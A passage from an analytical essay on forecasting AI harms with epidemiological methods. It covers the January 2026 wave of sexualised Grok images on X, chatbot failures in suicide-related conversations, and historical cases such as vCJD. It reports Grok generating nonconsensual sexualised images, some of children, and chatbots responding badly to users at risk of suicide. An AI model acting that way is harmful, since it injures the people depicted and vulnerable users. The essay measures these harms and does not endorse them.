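Two days later, Reuters counted 102 attempts in ten minutes to have Grok edit photos of people in this way, according to Dawn's *Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot is facing widespread backlash on X*. Reuters said it could not determine the full scale. In the first full week of January, deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh tracked Grok's account for 24 hours and found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudified images an hour, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

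Both later estimates multiply a total number of images by the share that was sexual. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January. With the help of AI, it classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the calculation, which multiplies 4.6 million images by that share to get 3,002,712.

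Conger and colleagues ran two AI models on 525,000 images from the first week of January. One model picked out images containing women, and the other judged whether an image was sexual. Reporters then checked a selection by hand. At least 41% of the images were probably sexualised images of women. Scaled up to a total of about 4.4 million images, that share gives 1.8 million.

| Period observed | Who counted | What they counted | Per minute | Total for the wave |
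|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December | Copyleaks | sexualised images of women, no clear consent | 1 | 15,800 if the rate held for 11 days |
| 2 January | Reuters | attempts to get such edits | 10 | 162,000 if the rate held for 11 days |
| One day around 5 January | Oh | sexually suggestive or nudified images | 112 | 1.8 million if the rate held for 11 days |
| 31 December to 8 January | Conger and colleagues | sexualised images of women | 139 | at least 1.8 million in 9 days |
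| 29 December to 8 January | CCDH | sexualised images of anyone | 190 | 3.0 million in 11 days |

CCDH's figure is 190 times Copyleaks' because Copyleaks undercounted and Grok's output then grew. Before 31 December, Grok was posting about 24 images of all kinds a minute. For *Grok Unleashed*, the data report behind AI Forensics' brief, Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January and found that 53% showed people in minimal attire, such as underwear or swimwear. If that share held before the surge, Grok was posting about 13 such images a minute, 13 times Copyleaks' count of one a minute. The remaining factor of 15 is mostly growth. A forecaster who knew exactly what Copyleaks had missed but assumed a flat rate would still have estimated far too low.

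The split between images Copyleaks missed and later growth is rough. Copyleaks looked on the day of Musk's post, when Grok may already have been posting more than 24 images a minute. If so, Copyleaks missed more images than the split suggests, and later growth explains less of the gap between the early and later figures.

Sampling error explains almost none of the gap between the CCDH and Times estimates. A random sample of 20,000 has a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points, or 30,000 images. Most of the gap comes from different definitions. CCDH counted men as well as women, and it counted anyone in a sexual position or in revealing clothing such as swimwear. Bouchaud found that 81% of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women. Applying that share to CCDH's 3.0 million leaves about 2.4 million. CCDH's two extra days explain little of the remaining gap, since Grok posted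 far fewer images on those days. The rest probably reflects the Times's deliberately cautious rule for what counts as sexual.

Oh's numbers are harder to reconcile with the other estimates. TechSpot reports that Oh classed 85% of Grok's images as sexualised, a higher share than anyone else found. At that share, 6,700 sexualised images an hour implies a total of only about 190,000 images a day, while the Times's average was 490,000. Either Grok produced far fewer images than usual that day or Oh's collection missed more than half of them.

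None of the large estimates measures consent. CCDH did not look at the original photos or the requests, as Particle News' *Report says Grok flooded X with 3 million sexualized images* notes, so its 3.0 million includes images that adult creators requested of themselves. These were probably a small minority. Bouchaud found that 95% of the posts calling on Grok were replies, and that in 97.5% of those replies the user was responding to somebody else. But these figures cover every use of Grok, including factual questions, so they can't be used to calculate how many of the 3.0 million images were nonconsensual.

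The estimate for children is much less certain because it rests on only 101 images in CCDH's sample. Scaling up from these gives a total of about 23,000, with a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone. Bouchaud's sample was the same size, but a manual check found only 30 images of young women or girls in minimal attire. The two samples cover different days and use different rules for what to count, and with so few images, changing the rules can alter the total threefold.

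### What a model would have needed on 2 January

A forecaster projecting the wave on 2 January from the Copyleaks and Reuters counts would have seen the rate rise from 1 to 10.2 a minute in two days, an exponential growth rate of 1.16 a day. Continuing that growth to 8 January gives about 13 million images, while holding the rate flat gives 162,000. CCDH's later estimate falls within this range, which is wide enough to include almost any guess.

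Much of that growth may not have been real. Copyleaks counted finished images under a strict rule, while Reuters counted attempts. Switching from the first count to the second has the same effect as a sudden rise in the reporting fraction f.

Daily totals would have been better, but they do not follow an epidemic curve. Conger and colleagues' chart shows Grok's output peaking at nearly 600,000 images a day. The nine-day total was 4.4 million, so the daily average was more than 80% of the peak. Even slow exponential growth, doubling once a week and reaching 600,000 on the last day, would have produced only about 3.7 million images. Output must therefore have risen steeply at the start and then stayed high. Any exponential phase after Musk's post ended within two or three days, which leaves only two or three daily totals for fitting a growth curve.

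The wave may have had an earlier phase, before Musk posted anything. CCDH's total of 4.6 million covers the same days as the Times's total plus 29 and 30 December. The difference between the totals is 120,000 to 220,000 images, or 60,000 to 110,000 a day for those two days. The same arithmetic gives 13,000 to 27,000 a day for the week before, which suggests that daily output had already at least doubled. This inference is fragile, because an error of about 3% in either total would eliminate the apparent increase.

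A compartmental model also requires counts of users, but all of these figures are counts of images. The 20,000 images in Bouchaud's sample came from 8,500 users. Copyleaks' *Follow-Up* (2026) describes one user who made about 50 sexualised images of women in workplace settings in one day. Image counts can therefore rise without new users. To project the wave, a forecaster would have needed to know how many people on X were willing to make such images, how long each would keep going and how many others each would draw in. Only X could have estimated these numbers, and it published none of them.

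The date of the countermeasure was just as hard to predict. By 6 January, according to Copyleaks, X seemed to be blocking some wordings, and users were finding others. X introduced the paywall two or three days later, a decision that nobody could have predicted from the number of images over time. Because output had levelled off, each day of delay added a similar number of images instead of multiplying the total, as it would in a growing epidemic. At CCDH's average of about 270,000 sexualised images a day, a paywall on 2 January instead of 8 January would have prevented roughly 1.6 million.

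### Imitation in public, and one very loud broadcast

Several features of the wave are consistent with contagion. Each image appeared in a public thread next to the request that had produced it, so anyone who saw the image could also see how to make one. Bouchaud found different users sexualising the same teenager's photos under one post. Copyleaks saw users taking each other's images of celebrities further and interpreted this as collaboration and competition. If Copyleaks is right that the practice spread from adult creators to everyone else, that was also imitation.

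Other features fit a broadcast. The tool reached users across X without anyone having to pass it on, X's owner advertised it, and news coverage followed within days. One would expect a steep jump to a high plateau if a large audience heard about the tool at the same time.

But the jump does not rule out contagion. An infection takes days to pass from one person to the next, whereas someone who sees an edited photo on X can request another within seconds. Imitation could pass through dozens of generations between daily counts, which would show only a sudden jump. Hourly counts might help show whether contagion caused the jump, and so might X's logs, if they record whether people had seen such an image before they first requested one. Even that would not prove imitation, because people who follow the same accounts may have the same tastes.

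Most likely, imitation started the trend in late December and Musk's post then spread it to a far larger audience. In the Bass model, the post would be a sudden burst of outside influence, which a forecaster who fitted the model on 30 December would have had no reason to include.

The wave's decline looks less like an epidemic's. When X put image-making behind a paywall, users who did not pay immediately lost the use of Grok's account, however much they still wanted to make images. After a government closes schools, by contrast, people who are already infected stay ill and can still infect their families.

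### One entry for three million images

The AI Incident Database records the whole wave as a single entry, *Incident 1329*, with 29 news reports and an incident date of 25 December. The database counts repeats as variants of the first case, so it would have had one entry whether the wave produced three hundred images or three million. A model fitted to entries would have had only one data point throughout the wave.

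A few offshoots have their own entries. One concerns sexualised images of Renée Good, who was killed in Minneapolis in January. Another, entry 1619 on the AI Incident Database's *xAI* page, concerns an Arkansas photographer accused of using Grok to make abuse images from pictures of child clients.

The OECD's automated monitor instead split the wave into separate entries that reflect the timing of news stories. *Grok AI Image Editing Sparks Global Outcry Over Non-Consensual Sexualized Images* (2026) gathers dozens of articles from the first days of January. *Grok AI Under Global Scrutiny for Generating Sexualized and Abusive Deepfake Content* (2026) includes articles from 21 January, and *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* covers CCDH's estimate. The last entry's AI-generated summary also describes all 3 million images as non-consensual, which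 CCDH had not established.

The images themselves were a better record, but they could disappear. By 15 January, only 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible in posts on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. A count of those images begun that day would have missed most of them.

### After the limits

The limits reduced how many sexualised images Grok posted publicly. AI Forensics found that around half of Grok's images showed people in minimal attire at the turn of the year, and fewer than 10% did on 13 and 14 January. Paying users had made 22% of the images before the paywall and made virtually all of them afterwards. If those users kept up their old pace and few people newly subscribed, Grok's total public output fell to roughly 22% of its earlier level. The share showing people in minimal attire fell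 to at most a fifth of what it had been, so public output of those images fell to less than 5% of its earlier level.

It is unclear which measure caused the decline. The share had already fallen by the time X announced its second limit, so X may have tightened the filters before saying so, or paying users may have wanted different pictures. Some of the activity may also have moved to Grok's app and website, where outsiders cannot count it. AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity.

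Fontana and colleagues measured what was left on X. From 19 February to 27 March, they used ten accounts to sample Grok's public replies at random times and collected about 2 million conversations. Grok had made an image in 51,477 of these, and 50,041 still had their images available. A vision-language model flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user had explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok had complied. One researcher reviewed them all and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations with available images. The share falls to 2.94% if we exclude the 57 in which the user claimed to be the person in the picture.

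It is tempting to set this 3% beside CCDH's 65% and conclude that the problem shrank by 95%, but the two shares measure different things:

- CCDH judged how an image looked, while Fontana and colleagues also required an explicit request about a real person. Many images that CCDH counted would fail the second test.
- CCDH's share is of images. The later one is of conversations, and nearly all of those came from paying users.
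- Fontana and colleagues could not retrieve the pictures from 1,436 conversations, possibly because X or the users had deleted them. If every one of those was abusive, the share would be 5.8%.

They collected nothing from before the limits, and say they cannot tell whether the abuse rose, fell or stayed the same. The share also doesn't show changes in how many images Grok made. Bouchaud estimates that at the turn of the year, at least a quarter of the posts calling on Grok asked for an image. In February and March, Grok made an image in only 2.5% of sampled conversations. Requests are not the same as finished images, but a tenfold difference suggests that people were using the account for pictures much less.

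The follow-up also makes it hard to give the wave a final size, because confirmed cases turned up throughout the five weeks and exceeded 4% of image conversations on several days. A model in which transmission decays towards zero would have projected almost none by then. If Grok was back to its December average of 35,000 images a day and 3% of them were abusive, it would produce about 1,000 abusive images a day and take eight years to add another 3 million. The total for the harm therefore depends on the cut-off date, although the total for the January surge is fairly definite.

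A small group of users produced much of this remainder. The 1,526 cases came from 839 people. Of these, 170 had at least two cases each and together accounted for 857 cases, or 56%. The nine most active accounted for 309. Some of the other 669 people probably made repeat requests too, since the sample included only part of what each person did.

An epidemic model that settles at a steady level assumes that new cases come from new recruits or from people who stopped and restarted. Here, more than half came from people who apparently never stopped. If X had banned each user after their first confirmed case, it would have prevented 687 of the 1,526 cases (45%), provided nobody came back with another account. The other 55% were first cases in the sample, so these bans would not have stopped them.

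## Harms that do not spread from case to case

Common-source harm, such as car crashes or a chatbot's bad advice, reaches many people from one product or event without passing between them. Harm from Grok requests could spread because users could see and copy each other's requests. Forecasting common-source harm therefore requires different calculations.

Columbia University's *Types of epidemic* distinguishes two kinds of common-source outbreak. In a point-source outbreak, everyone is exposed to the cause at the same time. In a continuous-source outbreak, people are exposed over a long period, as with polluted drinking water. A software update that wrongly locks thousands of accounts in one afternoon resembles a point-source outbreak, and a chatbot that mishandles talk of suicide for a year resembles a continuous-source one.

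### Users multiplied by risk

Leaving f out of the formula for recorded cases gives the true number of cases in a month. Adding up the months gives the total:

total cases = sum over all months of (exposure × harm per unit of exposure)

The sum runs until the company fixes or withdraws the product. R0 has no meaning here, because no case causes another. Setting it to zero would wrongly predict that the harm stops at once, as an epidemic would, when a faulty product keeps harming people for as long as they use it.

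Suppose a product has 10 million users, gains 10% more each month, and harms one user in 10,000 each month. It causes 1,000 cases in the first month, 1,100 in the second, and about 21,000 in the first year. Cases grow exponentially, as they do at the start of an outbreak. A forecaster who mistook this for an epidemic and assumed each case stays infectious for a month would get an R0 of 1.1. Using the final-size relation, the forecaster would then predict that the wave will end after reaching 18% of the population, or 1.8 million people if only the original users are at risk.

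When harms do not spread from case to case, the total depends on how many people use the product and what the company does. An epidemic slows down as susceptible people run out, but there is no reason to expect that here. At one harm per 10,000 users a month, it would take nearly 580 years to harm half of a fixed group of users.

| After the first year | Total cases after three years |
|---|---|
| Users keep growing by 10% a month | 299,000 |
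| The company halves the risk, and users keep growing | 160,000 |
| The number of users stops growing | 90,000 |
| The company withdraws the product | 21,000 |

The first twelve monthly counts are the same in every row.

Countermeasures also work differently on harms that do not spread. Halving transmission ends an epidemic with an R0 of 1.1, because each case then causes fewer than one new case on average. Halving a product's risk only halves the number of cases, and if the number of users grows by 10% a month, cases return to their old level in just over seven months. But withdrawing a product stops new harm immediately, whereas 93% of China's reported COVID-19 cases came after its countermeasures had begun.

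Forecasters have fitted an epidemic curve to American drug deaths, even though these deaths depend on a product. *Applying Farr's Law to project the drug overdose mortality epidemic in the United States* (Darakjy, Brady and colleagues, 2014) used a nineteenth-century rule that epidemics rise and fall in a roughly symmetrical curve. The researchers divided each year's deaths by the previous year's to get a growth factor, and assumed it would shrink by 1.24% every year. Deaths had grown by a factor of 1.08 in 2011, so the factor would fall below 1 in 2018. The projection peaked at about 50,000 deaths a year in 2016 and 2017 and fell to 41,686 in 2022.

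In fact, *The American fentanyl epidemic* (Wickizer, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) reports that unintentional overdoses of fentanyl alone killed 70,813 people in 2022, up from 2,139 in 2012. The method always projects a decline when the growth factor is shrinking, but here it was shrinking only on average. The 1.24% was a five-year mean, and growth had been speeding up in the last three of those years. Using only those three years would have projected growth that sped up forever.

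Darakjy and colleagues said that nobody knew whether the rule applied to non-infectious harms, and that drug use may be partly contagious. They also warned that users might switch to heroin as prescription drugs became harder to get. But a curve fitted to past deaths contains no information about the next drug to enter the supply, and the same is true of a curve fitted to AI incidents and the next model release.

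### Where 4 million bad conversations come from

The estimates of Mengesha and colleagues for chatbots and suicide apply common-source arithmetic to a real AI harm. They found no direct count of the conversations in which a chatbot responded badly, so they built one from public figures in five steps:

1. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million a year later and about 850 million in December 2025. They filled in the months between with straight lines.
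2. About 18% of those users were in the United States.
3. ChatGPT received between 75% and 60% of web traffic to the main chatbots, with the share falling over time. Dividing by that share gives American users of all chatbots, who went from 34 million to 243 million a week.
4. In any week, 0.15% of users have a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.
5. The chatbot responds badly in 60% of those conversations up to July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

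The paper publishes only yearly totals, but the inputs are enough to reconstruct individual months approximately.

| Month | US weekly users | Conversations about suicide | Failure rate | Bad conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 34 million | 220,000 | 60% | 130,000 |
| July 2025 | 160 million | 1.0 million | 60% | 630,000 |
| December 2025 | 243 million | 1.6 million | 8% | 130,000 |

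The yearly number of bad conversations rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, a factor of 1.7, while the number of all conversations about suicide tripled. Harm per conversation therefore fell to about 0.57 (1.7 / 3) of its earlier level. (The paper prints this fraction upside down, as 3 / 1.7, but its answer of 0.55 is close.) Total harm rose because use grew by more than the replies improved.

The monthly figures are less worrying than the yearly ones. About four fifths of the bad conversations in 2025 came before August, when OpenAI replaced its default model, GPT-4o, with GPT-5. By December the monthly number had returned to its level of two years earlier, even though there were seven times as many users. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that comparing whole periods can make a spike and reversal look like a steady rise.

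Even a forecaster who knew the exact number of users and the failure rate in July 2025 would have struggled to predict December's total. Extending the growth in users to December at a 60% failure rate gives 950,000 bad conversations that month, seven times the figure in the table. An accurate forecast would also have required knowing that a new model was coming and how well it would behave.

### Testing the inputs

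The first four steps estimate how many conversations there were. The failure rate comes entirely from the fifth step, so the finding that chatbots became safer per conversation depends on OpenAI's tests of its own models.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) explains that the company chose conversations for those tests that were likely to provoke bad replies, and that the resulting error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". Applying these rates to every conversation about suicide probably makes the totals too high. If the true rates were a tenth as high throughout, there would have been 240,000 bad conversations in 2024 and 400,000 in 2025, with the same percentage growth.

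The size of the improvement is also uncertain. On OpenAI's automated test of self-harm conversations, the August version of GPT-5 gave a bad reply 23% of the time and the October version 9%, a fall of about 60%. The company estimates a similar fall of 65% in real use. But clinicians found only 52% fewer bad replies from the October version than from GPT-4o, whereas going from 60% to 8% is a fall of 87%. If GPT-4o failed 60% of the time, the clinicians' figure implies that the October version failed 29% of the time. Using 29% from August onwards gives about 5.2 million bad conversations in 2025 and a failure rate of 42% for the year. Chatbots still became safer per conversation, but December would have had about 460,000 bad conversations instead of 130,000.

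Other companies' chatbots matter more each year because ChatGPT's share of use has been falling. By December 2025, more than a third of the estimated conversations took place on chatbots for which Mengesha and colleagues had no data. If those chatbots had kept failing 60% of the time, the overall failure rate for 2025 would be about 43% instead of 33%. Even if they had failed in every such conversation in 2025, the overall rate would have been about 57%, just below the 60% assumed for 2024. The estimated fall in the failure rate is therefore fairly robust to assumptions about how other chatbots performed, provided that their users talk about suicide about as often as ChatGPT users do.

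That proviso may not hold for companion apps, which play a character and tend to agree with the user. The largest, Character.AI, had 45 million monthly users in 2025. That is far fewer than ChatGPT had, but companion apps are popular with teenagers, who feature in most of the prominent suicide cases. The average risk across all chatbots could fall while the risk to teenagers on one app rose.

OpenAI measured the 0.15% only once, in autumn 2025, and called it an initial estimate. With about 800 million weekly users, it meant 1.2 million people a week, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. If OpenAI's software wrongly flags just 0.05% of users, a third of the people counted in the 0.15% are false alarms. The share may also have grown as people became used to confiding in chatbots. If it was 0.1% in 2024, conversations about suicide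 rose 4.5-fold from 2024 to 2025 instead of threefold.

The calculation also does not give a number of people. One person in distress who returns every week for a year adds 52 to the total, and most bad replies presumably do not lead to an injury. The incident databases are closer to counting people. Excluding general stories, safety tests and duplicates, AIID had two individual cases in 2024 and six in 2025, while the OECD's monitor had one and then three. Both counts tripled, as did the estimated number of conversations, but one or two late reports could change either ratio.

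### When harm takes years to appear

Harm can appear some time after the exposure that caused it. If a product harms people slowly, the cases recorded so far are only those that developed fastest, and more will appear after the company has fixed the product.

Epidemiologists handle such delays with back-calculation, which works backwards from cases to the exposures that caused them. Sun, Nishiura and Xiao (2020), in *Modeling methods for estimating HIV incidence*, trace the method to early work on AIDS, which typically appears 8 to 11 years after infection in untreated patients. If Ij is the number of people infected in year j, and g(k) is the share of them who fall ill k years later, then

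expected cases in year i = I1 g(i − 1) + I2 g(i − 2) + … + Ii g(0)

The equation links infections, delays and cases. Anyone who knows two of these can work out the third.

Suppose 10% of the people a product harms show the harm in the same year, 20% a year later, 30% after two years and 40% after three. The record has 10 new cases in the first year, 40 in the second and 90 in the third. The first 10 cases are a tenth of the people harmed that year, so the product harmed 100 people in year one. That group accounts for 20 of the second year's cases, and the other 20 imply 200 people harmed in year two. In the third year, those two groups account for 30 and 40 cases, and the remaining 20 imply another 200 people harmed. The product has therefore harmed 500 people, and 360 of them will show the harm later even if the company withdraws the product today.

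As with nowcasting, the estimate for the latest period is the least reliable. Ten more cases in year three would raise that year's figure from 200 to 300. Sun and colleagues describe the same instability in estimates of recent HIV infections. They also note that the method depends heavily on the delay, which has to be estimated from other data and can change. Antiretroviral drugs, for example, lengthened the time from HIV infection to AIDS.

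Back-calculation also works for contagious diseases such as AIDS, but it projects only the cases that will result from past infections. When a harm comes from a common source that is gone, cases from past exposure are the only ones still to come. *Estimating the Location and Spatial Extent of a Covert Anthrax Release* applies the idea to simulated anthrax attacks, where officials would need to estimate from the first few patients how many people to treat.

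### Variant CJD and the missing delay

Britain faced this problem with variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD), a fatal brain disease that people caught from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease". The government announced the probable link in March 1996. By then, about 750,000 infected cattle had entered the food supply, according to *The transmission dynamics of BSE and vCJD* (Ghani, Donnelly and colleagues, 2002). Much of the population had been exposed, and nobody knew how long vCJD took to appear.

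The table shows how the upper limit of the same research group's projections changed. The later figures come from *Updated projections of future vCJD deaths in the UK* (Ghani, Donnelly and colleagues, 2003).

| Data up to the end of | Deaths by then | Upper limit of the projection |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 23 | more than 1 million |
| 1999 | 56 | 140,000 |
| 2000 | 84 | 50,000 |
| 2001 | 104 | 7,000 |
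| 2002 | 121 | 540 |

(The first two limits are for the whole epidemic and the last three for future cases only.)

*Estimating future variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease cases in the UK* (Roberts, Riley and colleagues, 2025) reports a final British total of 178 cases, with no new ones since 2016. That total was within the range projected in 1997, but the range ran from a few dozen cases to a million, which is too wide to be of much use to a health service.

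A simplified calculation shows how the delay produces such a range. If all infections happened in mid-1989, and incubation periods vary relative to their mean as much as Roberts and colleagues later estimated, the total is the 23 deaths divided by the share of deaths that should have occurred by the end of 1997.

| Mean incubation period | Share of deaths by the end of 1997 | Implied total |
|---|---|---|
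| 12 years | 13% | 170 |
| 15 years | 2.8% | 820 |
| 20 years | 0.16% | 14,000 |
| 30 years | 0.0005% | 4.4 million |

Roberts and colleagues estimate a mean of 12 years, so the first row is close to what happened. The match is partly luck, because moving the infections by one year would roughly halve or double that row's total. More importantly, every row is compatible with 23 deaths.

Deaths recorded before the peak could not show how large the vCJD epidemic would become, because a long incubation period with many infections can produce the same early curve as a short one with few. Ghani and colleagues said that the incubation period could not be estimated from case numbers alone until the epidemic had clearly peaked. They plotted about 15,000 scenarios that fitted the deaths up to 1999. Other groups reached different limits from similar data. In *The epidemics of bovine spongiform encephalopathy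 and variant Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease*, Smith reported in 2003 that some researchers would not rule out tens of thousands of cases, while others put the limit ten times lower.

Deaths peaked at 28 in 2000, and forecasts soon became accurate. The 2003 paper's best estimate was 40 future cases, and there were eventually 57. *Epidemiological evidence of higher susceptibility to vCJD in the young* projected a total of 172, six too few, though it also projected that the epidemic would be over by 2010.

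Scientists knew the delay for cattle much earlier because they had deliberately infected some and waited. The first animal showed signs after 34 months, and the fitted mean delay was five years. A model that used BSE cases up to the end of 1995 predicted the next few years well. It also estimated that only one infected animal in five ever became a confirmed case, mainly because farmers sent most cattle to slaughter before the disease could show.

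A laboratory that searched stored appendixes for hidden human infections found signs of infection in one of 8,318. Adding this result to the 2003 model raised its best estimate of future cases from 40 to 100, which was further from the truth. Later surveys found such signs in one appendix in 2,000 to 4,000, which would mean 15,000 to 30,000 carriers in a population of 60 million. Either most carriers never fall ill, or the test also detects something else. Roberts and colleagues note that some positive samples came from before the BSE epidemic and others from people born after the strict food controls of 1996. An audit of chatbot conversations could mislead in the same way if few of the bad replies it found ever led to harm.

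Nobody has an estimate of the usual delay between a chatbot's first harmful response and the resulting harm, the equivalent of a disease's incubation period. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 reports from a survey. Among the 64 reports that gave a length of chatbot use, the median was 12 months, and half fell between 5 and 24 months. Length of use can be longer than the delay, because someone may have used a chatbot for months before it first said anything harmful. But if harm often builds up over the course of a year, cases will keep appearing long after a company improves its model, and observers may wrongly conclude that the improvement failed.

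### Harms with a source and some copying

Some harms have a common source and also spread. Course notes on the learning platform OppiaMobile call this a mixed epidemic, in which an outbreak from one source continues by spreading between people. The variant CJD epidemic was slightly mixed, since three of the British patients caught the disease from blood transfusions. *Uncertainty in the Tail of the Variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease Epidemic in the UK* (Garske and Ghani, 2010) found that transfusions alone could not sustain the epidemic, even without further controls.

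If each case leads to an average of R others and R is below 1, contagion multiplies the number of cases from the source by 1 / (1 − R), as in the model of mass shootings.

For vCJD, R was about 3 / 178, or 0.017, so contagion added less than 2% to the total. An AI harm could have a much more even mix of independent and contagious cases. Suppose a fault in an image generator lets 1,000 people a month discover how to make abusive pictures, and each user shows an average of 0.4 others how to do it. The total settles at about 1,670 new users a month, of whom about 670 learned from another user.

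Fixing the fault stops both groups, because the trick no longer works for anyone. Banning people who share it would prevent at most the 670. But if other image generators have the same fault, people who know the trick can use it there. If each user showed the trick to 1.2 others instead, the number of users would grow without any new discoveries, and a forecaster would need an epidemic model. The first few cases would be nearly the same at either rate of sharing, since most early users would have found the trick themselves.

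### Would removing one case prevent others?

For most harms, the test of whether they spread is whether preventing one case would have prevented others. If it would, the harm spreads; otherwise the cases are independent, and the total is exposure multiplied by risk.

The test follows from an assumption behind much of epidemiology that one person's illness does not affect another's. *Environmental Determinants of Infectious Disease* explains why cholera violates this assumption. Cholera patients further contaminate the water that looks like a common source, so each case adds to everyone else's exposure. BSE spread similarly among cattle, because farmers fed them the remains of other cattle. Removing one infected cow could have prevented more cases in cattle, but removing one human patient would almost never have prevented another human case.

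| AI harm | Would removing one case prevent others? |
|---|---|
| A self-driving car hits a cyclist | No |
| An AI scribe puts a false statement in a patient's record | Not for other patients |
| A chatbot encourages a user's suicide | Usually not, though publicity about a suicide can lead to more |
| A research paper cites a source that a chatbot invented | Possibly, if later authors copy the reference |
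| An AI agent passes harmful instructions to other agents | Yes, if they act on the instructions and pass them on |

Whether voice-cloning scams spread from case to case can depend on whether the cases are victims or scammers. Victims are independent of each other, because sparing one does not spare the next. Stopping a scammer spares all of that scammer's future victims, but scamming is contagious only if the scammer would have led other people to start.

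Calculations based on exposure are hard to apply to scams. When Mengesha and colleagues tried them on cyberattacks and deepfake scams, they could not classify the trend in either, because attackers do not disclose how often they try and failed attempts go unreported. They could classify the trend in voice-clone fraud only by counting a broad population as exposed, rather than just the people scammers had targeted.

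During an ongoing wave, deciding whether cases spread from one to another or share a cause is often a matter of judgement, because data on who did what may not distinguish the two. Withdrawing the product gives some evidence. Common-source cases should stop almost at once if the harm has no long delay and people can't switch to a similar product, while contagious misuse is more likely to continue elsewhere.

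One case doesn't cause another, but a shocking enough case can end the exposure sooner, so removing it can also lead to more cases. If the Cruise robotaxi had not dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, the company would probably have kept its cars on the road and had more collisions.
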